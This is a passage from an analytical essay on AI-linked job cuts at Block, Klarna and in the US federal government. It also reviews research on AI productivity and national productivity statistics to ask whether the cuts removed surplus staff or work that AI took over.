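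Block's results after February were strong. Gross profit in the third quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese report, adds that spending on product development fell 11 per cent and concludes that AI was making up for the missing staff. But growth was already speeding up before the cut, from 9 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 24 per cent in the fourth, and much of it came from lending. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, report that gross profit rose 27 per cent at Cash App and 14 per cent at Square. Losses on loans and payments rose 65.6 per cent to $601.7 million.

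Block does not subtract those losses from gross profit. Gross profit rose by about $580 million from a year earlier, while the losses rose by about $240 million, or roughly 40 per cent of that gain. Adjusted operating income, which does allow for the losses, still rose by $443 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the increase almost entirely to lending, which probably understates the effect of the layoffs. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that Block expects the layoffs to save $800–900 million a year. That is $200–225 million a quarter, about half of the increase.

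There is also some evidence that AI took over real work. According to Block's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), each engineer made more than 2.5 times as many changes to live software in mid-April as in January. One AI tool made 15 per cent of the changes, with people making only the final decision. Faults per change fell by over 40 per cent from the previous quarter. If Block kept six engineers in ten, 2.5 times as many changes each would mean 1.5 times as many in total. But the average would also rise if the engineers who left had made the fewest changes, and a change can be trivial. In HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off*, an employee who helps colleagues use the tools said that about 95 per cent of AI-written code still needed human adjustments.

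Dorsey said in August that Block was shipping products faster than before, and *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that he thinks other companies can copy the strategy. Few of the dismissed staff have come back. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) counted about four rehired within weeks, including one whom Block said it had dismissed by clerical error. Ahuja expected to keep hiring in sales and AI engineering, and the company enlarged its field sales team in the first quarter. On 4 November it told more staff in customer operations, risk operations and training that it was eliminating their jobs. Dorsey had argued in February for one big cut, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust.

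The suspicion of AI washing in Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) is therefore reasonable but incomplete. Block seems to have had a long-standing surplus of staff and to have automated some useful work, but its accounts do not show how many of the 4,000 jobs were surplus and how many were automated. Any harm from the cut may show up late, because a lender with fewer people checking risk can grow quickly for a year or two before borrowers fail to repay, although Ahuja said in November that repayment was strong.

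### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made a more specific claim than Block. In February 2024 it said that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers settled their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and came back with the same problem 25 per cent less often. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

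The figure of 700 depends on how many chats each agent is assumed to have handled at once. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or some 2,600 people working 160 hours a month. For 700 people to handle them, each would have to manage almost four chats at a time. That is possible, because customers type slowly and agents can switch between them, but a small change in the assumption would move the figure by hundreds of jobs.

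Customers still had questions that needed answers, so AI mostly created this redundancy. The fall in repeat enquiries suggests there was a little waste as well. When a customer writes again because the first answer was bad, better training might have prevented the second conversation without AI.

Klarna bought most of its customer service from outside contractors, so the agents make up little of its own headcount. That headcount also fell because the company dismissed about 10 per cent of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and later stopped replacing most people who left. Its revenue more than doubled between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. Some of the office jobs were probably unneeded already, and AI may have made others unneeded, but people left gradually while the tools were improving, so their leaving dates don't help to tell the two kinds of job apart.

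In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. It began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept its AI assistant, though many commentators described the hiring as a reversal, and that November it said the AI was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company had found the limit of what customers would accept from a machine in 2025, which is a reason to keep some agents but doesn't show that it needed all the old ones.

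Nearly all of these figures come from Klarna. A reputation as an AI company was useful to it because it was preparing to sell shares in New York, which it did in September 2025. A better test would compare satisfaction over several months between similar customers, some sent to the assistant and others to a person. Klarna said only that satisfaction was about equal.

### The American government

President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to remove waste on his first day back in office in January 2025, with Musk as its public face. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, said that about 317,000 people left federal jobs that year and 68,000 joined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also counts postal workers, found that federal employment in January 2026 was 10.9 per cent below its October 2024 peak.

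The government's staff cuts are a poor test of waste because its methods did not pick out unneeded jobs. Agencies dismissed thousands of people in their first year or two because they had the weakest legal protection, and about 150,000 others accepted an offer to resign and stay on the payroll until September without working. The people readiest to resign may be those close to retirement or those with the best offers elsewhere, so even an agency with a real surplus could cut a tenth of its staff and lose people it needed.

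Some US agencies had to reverse cuts. The National Nuclear Security Administration dismissed about 300 people in February 2025 and took most of them back within days. The National Weather Service lost over 500 people and by August had permission to hire 450. In September the General Services Administration asked hundreds of dismissed employees to return. Refilling jobs when the workload has not grown is a sign that the cuts were hasty.

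Official measures of government output track spending on pay, so the evidence has to come from particular services. That evidence is mixed. The Department of Veterans Affairs offers the best support for the cuts. It lost almost 30,000 staff by September 2025, yet the number of disability claims waiting more than 125 days fell by over a third between January and August, with the help of overtime. But its hospitals reported 4,434 severe staff shortages in 2025, 50 per cent more than the year before, according to the department's inspector general. They were surveyed in the spring, before most of the departures, and the department called their answers subjective.

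The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, reported much shorter waits on its telephone line, but it had moved about 1,000 people from local offices to the phones. Its average also counts callers who accept a call back as having no wait. The tax service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, including nearly a third of the agents who examine complicated returns. Most people had already filed their returns, so the public noticed little. The Treasury loses money when audits aren't started, but the loss comes years later.

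The Government Accountability Office examined the Education Department's civil rights office, which investigates discrimination complaints. The department tried to cut about half of the office's staff in March 2025 and paid them not to work while courts considered the case. By December that had cost between $28.5 million and $38 million. Over six months the office closed more than 7,000 complaints, but about 90 per cent of those were dismissed, so a count of closed cases alone would have made the office look productive even with half its staff absent. The department then called the absent staff back to deal with the backlog.

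DOGE claimed savings of more than $200 billion, mostly from cancelled contracts, grants and leases. In August 2025 Politico examined $32.7 billion of the claimed contract savings and could confirm that about $1.4 billion had been recovered. Staff cuts could not have saved much, because civilian pay and benefits are roughly a twentieth of federal spending. Dismissing a tenth of the workforce saves about half of one per cent of that spending, even if nobody has to be replaced. Total spending rose by about 4 per cent in the 2025 financial year.

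The effect of the US federal staff cuts on output is hard to isolate because there is no second federal government that kept its staff, and the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025 added backlogs of its own. The best available test would be to compare offices that lost many people with similar ones that lost few, provided that auditors check the quality of the work as well as the quantity. Well-run cuts might have found real waste, but these cuts are better evidence of the harm done by choosing people by how easily they can be removed than of how much waste there was.

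### Why the survivors get the attention

Twitter stayed online after its deep staff cuts, and people arguing about staffing cite it far more often than WeWork, the office-rental company that shed more than half its staff after 2019 and went bankrupt in November 2023. WeWork's unaffordable leases explain its bankruptcy better than its staffing does. But people usually credit a deep cut when the company survives, and blame the problems that led to the cut when it fails.

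Suppose 100 companies each dismiss 40 per cent of their staff. Thirty were overstaffed, and all of them survive. The other 70 needed the people they dismissed, and within five years 40 of them close or sell themselves to a rival. Half of the 60 remaining companies had been overstaffed. Anyone who studies only those 60 will overestimate how common overstaffing was, because it applied to only 30 of the original 100.

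Publicity and sales growth make the bias worse. Executives whose cuts went well give interviews and recommend the method, as Dorsey has, while those whose cuts went badly have no reason to, and private companies don't have to publish anything. At growing companies, new sales can also hide the loss of useful people for years. Twitter's revenue fell, but unusually, people still discuss it as a success, mostly because they had expected the site to collapse.

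## Studies of AI at work: where the saved time goes

Suppose AI saves each of ten people in an office four hours a week. Together they save 40 hours, the equivalent of one full-time job, but none of the ten has become unnecessary. They might take on more work, check what the AI produced, or take longer breaks. The office loses a job only if a manager notices the saving, shares out one person's remaining work, and dismisses that person or leaves a vacancy unfilled. No study follows the saved time from the faster task to the lost job, but several published in 2025 and 2026 measure part of that process.

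### Faster tasks

AI makes people faster in most experiments. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed them and found gains of about 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. But over 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, whereas many office jobs consist largely of vague tasks that depend on other people.

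*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical recent trial, in which 50 product designers and 50 product managers were given three standard design tasks. Only some could use Figma Make, which builds a prototype from written instructions. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20 per cent less time, and the managers gained more than the designers. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. The trial also suggests how work might move between jobs. If managers can make their own prototypes, a company may need fewer designers, even though the designers' prototypes were useful.

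Experienced programmers are harder to speed up with AI, or at least the effect is harder to measure. In an early-2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 open-source developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, according to the economist Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

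METR (2026) then reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the original group were 18 per cent faster with AI, and 47 new recruits were 4 per cent faster. Neither result rules out zero gain. METR thinks the true gain is larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If developers submit only tasks on which AI saves no time, the trial will measure no gain, however much time AI saves on the others.

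A Swedish trial offers clearer evidence of AI taking over useful work. Two radiologists normally read each breast scan, because the second may catch a cancer the first missed. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard screening or to screening with AI support. With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692), and screening found more cancers (338 against 262), Imas reports. If a hospital later needs fewer radiologists, AI will have created that redundancy. However, the trial counted readings rather than jobs, and a hospital short of radiologists could use the saved time to see more patients.

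### More code, but less extra software

Software is a good place to check whether faster work becomes more output, because developers' tools record each step. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it is added. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). The average developer completed 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

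To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. By this estimate, AI raised a developer's output by about 50%. The rest of the increase occurred across all the developers at once in early 2026, and might have come from AI they all used or from something else.

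The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting changes to reach the target. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Gains were large in code that the company had started since 2022 and too small to tell from chance in older code. The company put no limit on what developers could spend on AI, and He and colleagues regard its results as close to the most a firm could expect.

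Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company coped mostly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise.

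That could mean some human reviews had always been a formality, which would be old waste that AI exposed. Even before the target, reviewers had approved about half of all pull requests without comment. But AI was now checking most of the code, so the company had not shown that it could have dropped those reviews without AI. The count of reverted changes would also miss faults that take years to cause trouble.

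He and colleagues do not report whether the company cut jobs. Since total pull requests tripled while the average per developer doubled, about one and a half times as many people must have been submitting them. Managers who had written little code also started contributing more. The company therefore seems to have used AI to produce more and to rearrange who did what.

Other developers report more checking. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 people surveyed said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers how many hours AI agents had saved them in the past week, a question that left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated work. If one engineer saves two hours by sending an unchecked draft and another spends three hours repairing it, such a survey records a saving.

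#### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the point where users can install the software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Their estimates below combine the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

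| Stage of the work | Level after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work. Suppose the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and people do no more work than before. With their estimates, the next stage produces

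(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The power of −3 reflects their estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort. If *A* is 1, the answer is 1. If *A* is enormous, the first term vanishes and the answer is about 1.59. However much code AI writes, then, the next stage can grow by no more than 59 per cent.

Autocomplete, which only helps with writing code, multiplied the number of lines by 3.28. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, predicts a 9 per cent rise in releases, and the measured rise was 10 per cent. Agents did better than the formula predicts at the middle stages because they also do some of that work.

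A 30 per cent rise in releases is still large, but users may not want the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Demirer and colleagues measure use by the total number of ratings that each month's new apps receive in their first three months, and that total did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Some of these apps are probably hobbies, and others may not have found users yet. But if companies paid people to make them, AI has helped produce more of the work that serves no one.

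Extra output can also be less varied. Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those working with AI each made 50 per cent more advertisements, with better text but worse images, and their advertisements were more alike.

### Hours, pay and new tasks in Denmark

If employers were cutting work as fast as AI saved it, AI users should be working fewer hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where they could match survey answers to official records. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI can help with, including accounting, software development and office work. They compared the pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT came out.

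Two years after its release, users and non-users had fared the same in pay and hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent on either. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated that users saved 3 per cent of their working time on average. If employers had cut users' hours by that much, the records should have shown it.

Most users (85 per cent) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote or drawing up rules for using it. Where employers promoted AI, about 17 per cent of users had new tasks, compared with 8 per cent where they did not. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

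This is the best evidence for reorganisation at the level of individual workers, and Denmark is a fair place to look for job losses because its employers can dismiss people fairly easily. But the survey does not show whether the other tasks were worth doing, so a clerk who spent a saved hour on a report that nobody reads would still count as having moved to another task.

AI also shortens some parts of the working week more easily than others. Eleanor Wiske Dillon and colleagues found that workers who used an AI tool spent three fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 25 per cent, but about as long in meetings as before. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) quotes their explanation that the tool mainly changed what people could change on their own. People can answer email faster by themselves, but they need others to agree to a shorter meeting, so some savings have to wait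 until other people change what they do, as with AT&T's dial telephones.

### Saved time as hidden slack

Workers may also keep the time for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Those who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 per cent of their working time, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, but roughly half saved almost nothing.

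Suh and Oh, of the Bank of Korea, also asked people to rate their current output, with 100 as their output before they used AI. If workers were using the saved time to produce more, those who saved the most should have reported the largest gains. But the correlation between time saved and output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time for leisure on the job. People who saved time also tended to be more satisfied even when their output had not risen, as one would expect if their work had become easier.

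The figures depend on workers' guesses about time and output, which are both hard to judge. Developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Careless answers push a correlation towards zero, so the true link between time and output may be stronger than it looks. Workers may also have spent some of the saved time on doing better work, which a question about volume would not measure.

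If Suh and Oh are right, AI is currently adding organisational slack. In an office of 26 clerks who each save 3.8 per cent of their time, the spare hours add up to about one full-time job. The employer still pays for 26 people and gets the same amount of work, so its productivity figures don't change. Each clerk still has useful work to do, as do the three analysts who share one person's job.

Suppose a new manager arrives two years later, notices the easy pace and cuts one post without losing any output. The office needed all 26 clerks until AI arrived, but the manager might well conclude that it had always been overstaffed. AI made the post unnecessary, as diesel locomotives did the fireman's. The firm's productivity would rise when the post was cut, although its technology had not changed that year.

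Workers have reasons not to tell their employers about the time AI saves them. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that where an employer does not openly encourage AI, workers have "limited space" to tell the boss that it has made them more productive and ask for more work. Fortune adds the old complaint that efficient workers are rewarded with more work.

### When AI makes work more intense

Some people work longer with AI. Jiang, Park and colleagues used time diaries to study how people divide their days between work and leisure, and concluded that AI may worsen overwork. But the diaries run from 2004 to 2023, so most are from before ChatGPT. At the company that wanted twice as many pull requests, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent.

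AI can also add to the strain of everyday work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31 per cent of technical staff said agents had increased their mental load, though 51 per cent said they had reduced it. When asked where they lost time, about half of those who answered mentioned wrong or poor output, some of it plausible enough to mislead. Scientific American reports that Berkeley researchers found engineers helping colleagues who had produced incomplete software with AI.

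These findings need not conflict with the Korean ones. A clerk with a fixed amount of work can finish early and relax, but a developer whose employer has publicly doubled the target cannot. An employer with plenty of customers also has more reason to want an extra hour of work when AI makes that hour more productive. The difference matters for Andreessen's argument because a team that works evenings to check AI's output is unlikely to include people with nothing to do.

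### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. By September 2025 the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Software development and customer service were among the hardest hit. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

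The timing casts doubt on the theory that AI caused the fall in hiring. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 briefing from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after American interest rates rose in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were already less likely to enter exposed occupations than earlier graduates. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler point to remote work as a possible cause, because beginners learn more slowly without colleagues nearby and are therefore less worth hiring.

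Brynjolfsson and his colleagues replied in February 2026 that interest rates do not fit the pattern across occupations. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but little exposed to AI. They also compared workers within the same firm at the same time, to remove whatever affected the whole firm. There, the link between AI exposure and falling employment became statistically significant only in 2024. They therefore answer the critics for the later years but concede much of the point about 2022 and 2023, when AI was probably too weak to replace many people.

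A more difficult objection comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen there too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. If AI were doing young people's work, their employment should have fallen most where people use it. Firms without AI might have hired less because they expected to adopt it soon, but then the cause would be that expectation rather than AI doing the work. The Danish records end in December 2024, so they cover only the first year in which the American effect is clear.

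American evidence on individual firms goes the other way. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and classed a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build AI into its operations. Junior employment fell at adopters compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. According to Imas, the adopters mostly hired fewer juniors and did not dismiss more of them. A firm that recruits specialists to install AI is probably changing more than one that lets its staff use a chatbot. This could explain why the two studies disagree. Such a firm may also have been planning to reorganise anyway.

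These losses do not look like a general cut in surplus staff. If big companies are as overstaffed as Andreessen thinks, there is no obvious reason why nearly all the surplus people should be under 26. A company that wanted to shrink quietly would start by not hiring, which mainly affects young people whatever their work is worth, but that would reduce their jobs across the firm. The payroll study instead found a gap between exposed and less exposed occupations within firms, which fits created redundancy better.

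AI could have helped beginners instead. In a study of 5,172 customer service agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 per cent on average and 30 per cent for novices. A novice therefore solves more problems for the same wage, but the same number of problems needs 23 per cent fewer novice hours. Novices keep their jobs only if the company has more customers to serve or uses them in place of experienced staff.

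Employers who keep juniors but let AI do their work may still run short of experienced staff, as railways without firemen risked running short of drivers. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn a new programming library, half of them with AI. The AI users did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others.

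### Firms that adopt AI

Firms that use a lot of AI are often growing. Ara Kharazian, Lisa Simon and Ryan Stevens studied customers of Ramp, an American expense-management company that can see what firms spend on AI. SIEPR reports that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10 per cent over the next two years, and that the firms spending the most per employee accounted for the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use of AI quickly eliminates office jobs.

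But a firm that is winning customers has money for AI and would have hired anyway. An unusually large share of Ramp's customers are also technology firms. The study shows that heavy use of AI and growth can go together, but not how many people those firms would have hired without AI. A firm's headcount can also rise while beginners lose out, for example if it adds ten engineers and stops hiring junior support staff.

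A European study by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues tried harder to separate cause from effect. It matched more than 12,000 European firms with similar American ones, using data from 2019 to 2024, so that a European firm's own success would not affect whether it was classed as likely to adopt AI. Adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent and did not reduce employment in the short run. Firms that spent more on training gained more. This result resembles that of the reorganising firm in the earlier example. But much of the period came before chatbots, so many of these firms were using older kinds of AI.

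Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, attribute the productivity gains of firms that invest in AI to what they call organisation capital, the lasting know-how that a particular firm builds up through experience. This would explain why the same AI tool helps one firm more than another, as computers did in the 1990s. A firm that dismisses experienced people to pay for AI may lose some of the knowledge that makes AI useful.

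### Managers and the content of jobs

There is little evidence so far on whether AI makes layers of management unnecessary. AI may reduce the need to coordinate. Open-source developers with AI spent more time on code and less on managing projects, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The same review found little organisational change in traditional companies, even where individual workers had become more productive. Office workers usually have a boss who expects updates, so they can't drop coordinating tasks as freely as open-source volunteers can.

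Job advertisements suggest that firms want more of the skills that managers use. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) cites a study by Gulati and colleagues in which employers wanted more cognitive and social skills in roles that adopted generative AI, and earlier work linking older forms of AI to more hiring of managers. Advertisements show what a firm wants from new hires, so it may be removing existing layers of management at the same time. Still, they suggest that a company adopting AI will not automatically need fewer people to supervise and make decisions. At the company with the pull-request target, managers went back to writing code, which changed their jobs without removing them.

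### What carries over to the agents of late 2026

Most of these studies describe AI that is already old. The table shows how recent each study's data is and which explanation its results fit best.

| Study | AI in use | Data up to | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbots | December 2024 | Reorganisation |
| Suh and Oh | Mostly chatbots and similar tools | June 2025 | Neither, because the saved time stays inside the job |
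| Payroll study of young workers | Whatever their employers used | September 2025 | Created redundancy, through fewer junior hires |
| He and colleagues | Coding assistants and agents | April 2026 | Reorganisation, with more output |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete and coding agents | Early to mid-2026 | Reorganisation, with some output that nobody uses |

The Danish result is the least likely to hold for agents. A chatbot that drafts a letter leaves somebody to ask for it, correct it and send it, while an agent can do all of that. In the GitHub data, each generation of tools took on later stages of the work, so the limit of 59 per cent applies only while people still have to do the next stage. If agents become reliable at reviewing and releasing software, the gain in releases could move much closer to the gain in code.

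He and colleagues did not find that people using AI pulled further ahead of those working without it after any of three new models came out between September 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence that better models add little, because by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, and a new model that also reviewed their code would have helped them too. Experiments also have more trouble finding a comparison group as agents become more useful, since METR's developers increasingly refuse to work without AI.

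Other obstacles have less to do with how good the AI is. Better agents do not give people more time to try new apps, and six colleagues still have to agree to cancel a meeting. Workers will still have reasons to keep quiet about the time they save, but larger savings are harder to hide. A clerk can easily conceal an hour and a half a week, but an agent that does 30 hours of the clerk's work leaves a record in the employer's software. If managers start reading those records, they could quickly cut jobs because of slack that AI created, and many of those jobs would look as if they had never been needed.

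## What national and industry statistics show since 2022

On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of American productivity growth in the third quarter from an annual rate of 3.6 per cent to 4.9 per cent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. The table splits growth in output per hour for businesses outside farming into its two parts.

| Growth, per cent a year | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
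|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

A single quarter's growth rate is weak evidence, because the annual rate is about four times the change within the quarter. Finding 0.3 per cent more output was enough to add 1.2 points to the rate. Over four quarters productivity grew by 2.4 per cent, slightly above its average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Recent years look strong mainly because growth from 2007 to 2019 was so weak. Factory output per hour, by contrast, fell slightly over the past year and has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019.

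Workers' share of what businesses produce fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share would fall if AI were taking over useful work or if companies were dismissing people who did nothing, because in both cases the wage bill falls and output does not. It would also fall if companies raised prices faster than pay.

### The argument that AI is responsible

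Brynjolfsson, who had studied how companies gained from computers, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect had become visible in the national figures. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*, he noted that the government had just cut its estimate of payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs while the economy kept growing strongly. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He thought the country was leaving the early part of the J-curve, when firms invest in reorganising but see little gain. According to Imas, Brynjolfsson added that most businesses still used AI for narrow tasks such as translation, while a few heavy users were doing weeks of work in hours.

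Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, had doubted that AI was showing up in national data but changed his mind in March. He calculated that output per hour was 2.2 per cent above the level that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for Congress, had forecast just before the pandemic. He also gave weight to studies of individual businesses.

Part of the evidence soon weakened. In early March the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity grew at a rate of 2.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, but within three weeks it cut the figure to 1.8 per cent, mostly because output had grown less than it first thought. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) gives growth for the whole year as 2.1 per cent, or 2.5 per cent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

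Even the original figures could not have shown that AI was the cause. Brynjolfsson is right that high output with much less labour is the hallmark of productivity growth, but the overstaffed firm in the earlier example achieved this without AI.

Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, compared each industry's productivity growth with the share of its firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity tended to grow about two percentage points a year faster in industries where that share was ten percentage points higher. AI use accounted statistically for 19 per cent of the differences in growth between industries. The link may also run the other way, because faster-growing industries may have had more money to spend on AI.

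AI use explained much less about which industries drove the national speed-up. The Kansas City economists measured how much more each industry added to national productivity growth than it had in the 2010s, and AI use accounted for under 3 per cent of the differences between industries. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported using less AI. Industries making up nearly two thirds of the economy together contributed nothing to the net gain.

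### The information sector

The best case for AI is the American information sector, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing. Its output rose by 35 per cent between the end of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, while its payroll fell by 10 per cent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). Output per job therefore rose by half. Most of that gain came from producing more, since output per job would have risen by 35 per cent even if payroll had stayed the same. A sector that was only cutting unneeded jobs would have had little or no output growth.

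Some of that gain would probably have come without AI. Output per job is about 19 per cent above what its 2005–2022 trend predicts. If the sector was on trend at the end of 2022, about half of the rise since then continues that trend. Some of the rest may come from selling AI to others. The Kansas City economists found that the sector's contribution to national growth had shifted from telecoms towards publishing and data processing, which includes renting out computing power. A company that fills a data centre with new chips and rents them to AI developers produces much more with hardly any extra staff, without necessarily automating anyone's job.

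Eric Basmajian of the research firm EPB Research grouped information, professional services and finance as heavy users of AI. Output per worker in these sectors has grown by about 5 per cent a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2 per cent. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. The three sectors produce about a quarter of private output, so by a rough calculation they account for two thirds of the speed-up. But American productivity fell in 2022, so starting the comparison at the end of that year makes later growth look stronger.

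Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 company finance chiefs and estimated, Imas reports, that AI raised output per worker in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services and by 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The finance chiefs expected the gains to roughly double in 2026. Gains of that size could explain a good part of the recent growth, but not the speed-up in 2023, when few firms used AI much. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI added only 0.01 points to total factor productivity in 2025.

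The finance chiefs said the gains came mostly from new products and reaching customers better, and less from cutting costs. They expected AI to reduce employment by under 0.4 per cent in 2026, with clerical jobs shrinking while firms hired more engineers and analysts. If they are right, AI has mostly been reorganising work.

### The argument that firms were releasing hoarded workers

In a July 2026 study for CSIS, Luck attributes the same speed-up to the labour market. Output per hour grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022. Output kept growing at about its old pace, while the growth of labour input slowed by about 1.3 points a year through 2025. Luck calculates that this slowdown accounts for slightly more than the whole pickup in total factor productivity, leaving no gain to attribute to technology.

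That last step assumes that firms did not need the missing hours. Luck accepts that if AI had been doing the work, output would also have kept growing while hours slowed, so he looks at capital as well. Businesses have been adding equipment and software more slowly than before the pandemic. That is odd if they were investing heavily in technology to replace people, unless, as in the J-curve theory, statisticians are missing a great deal of intangible investment.

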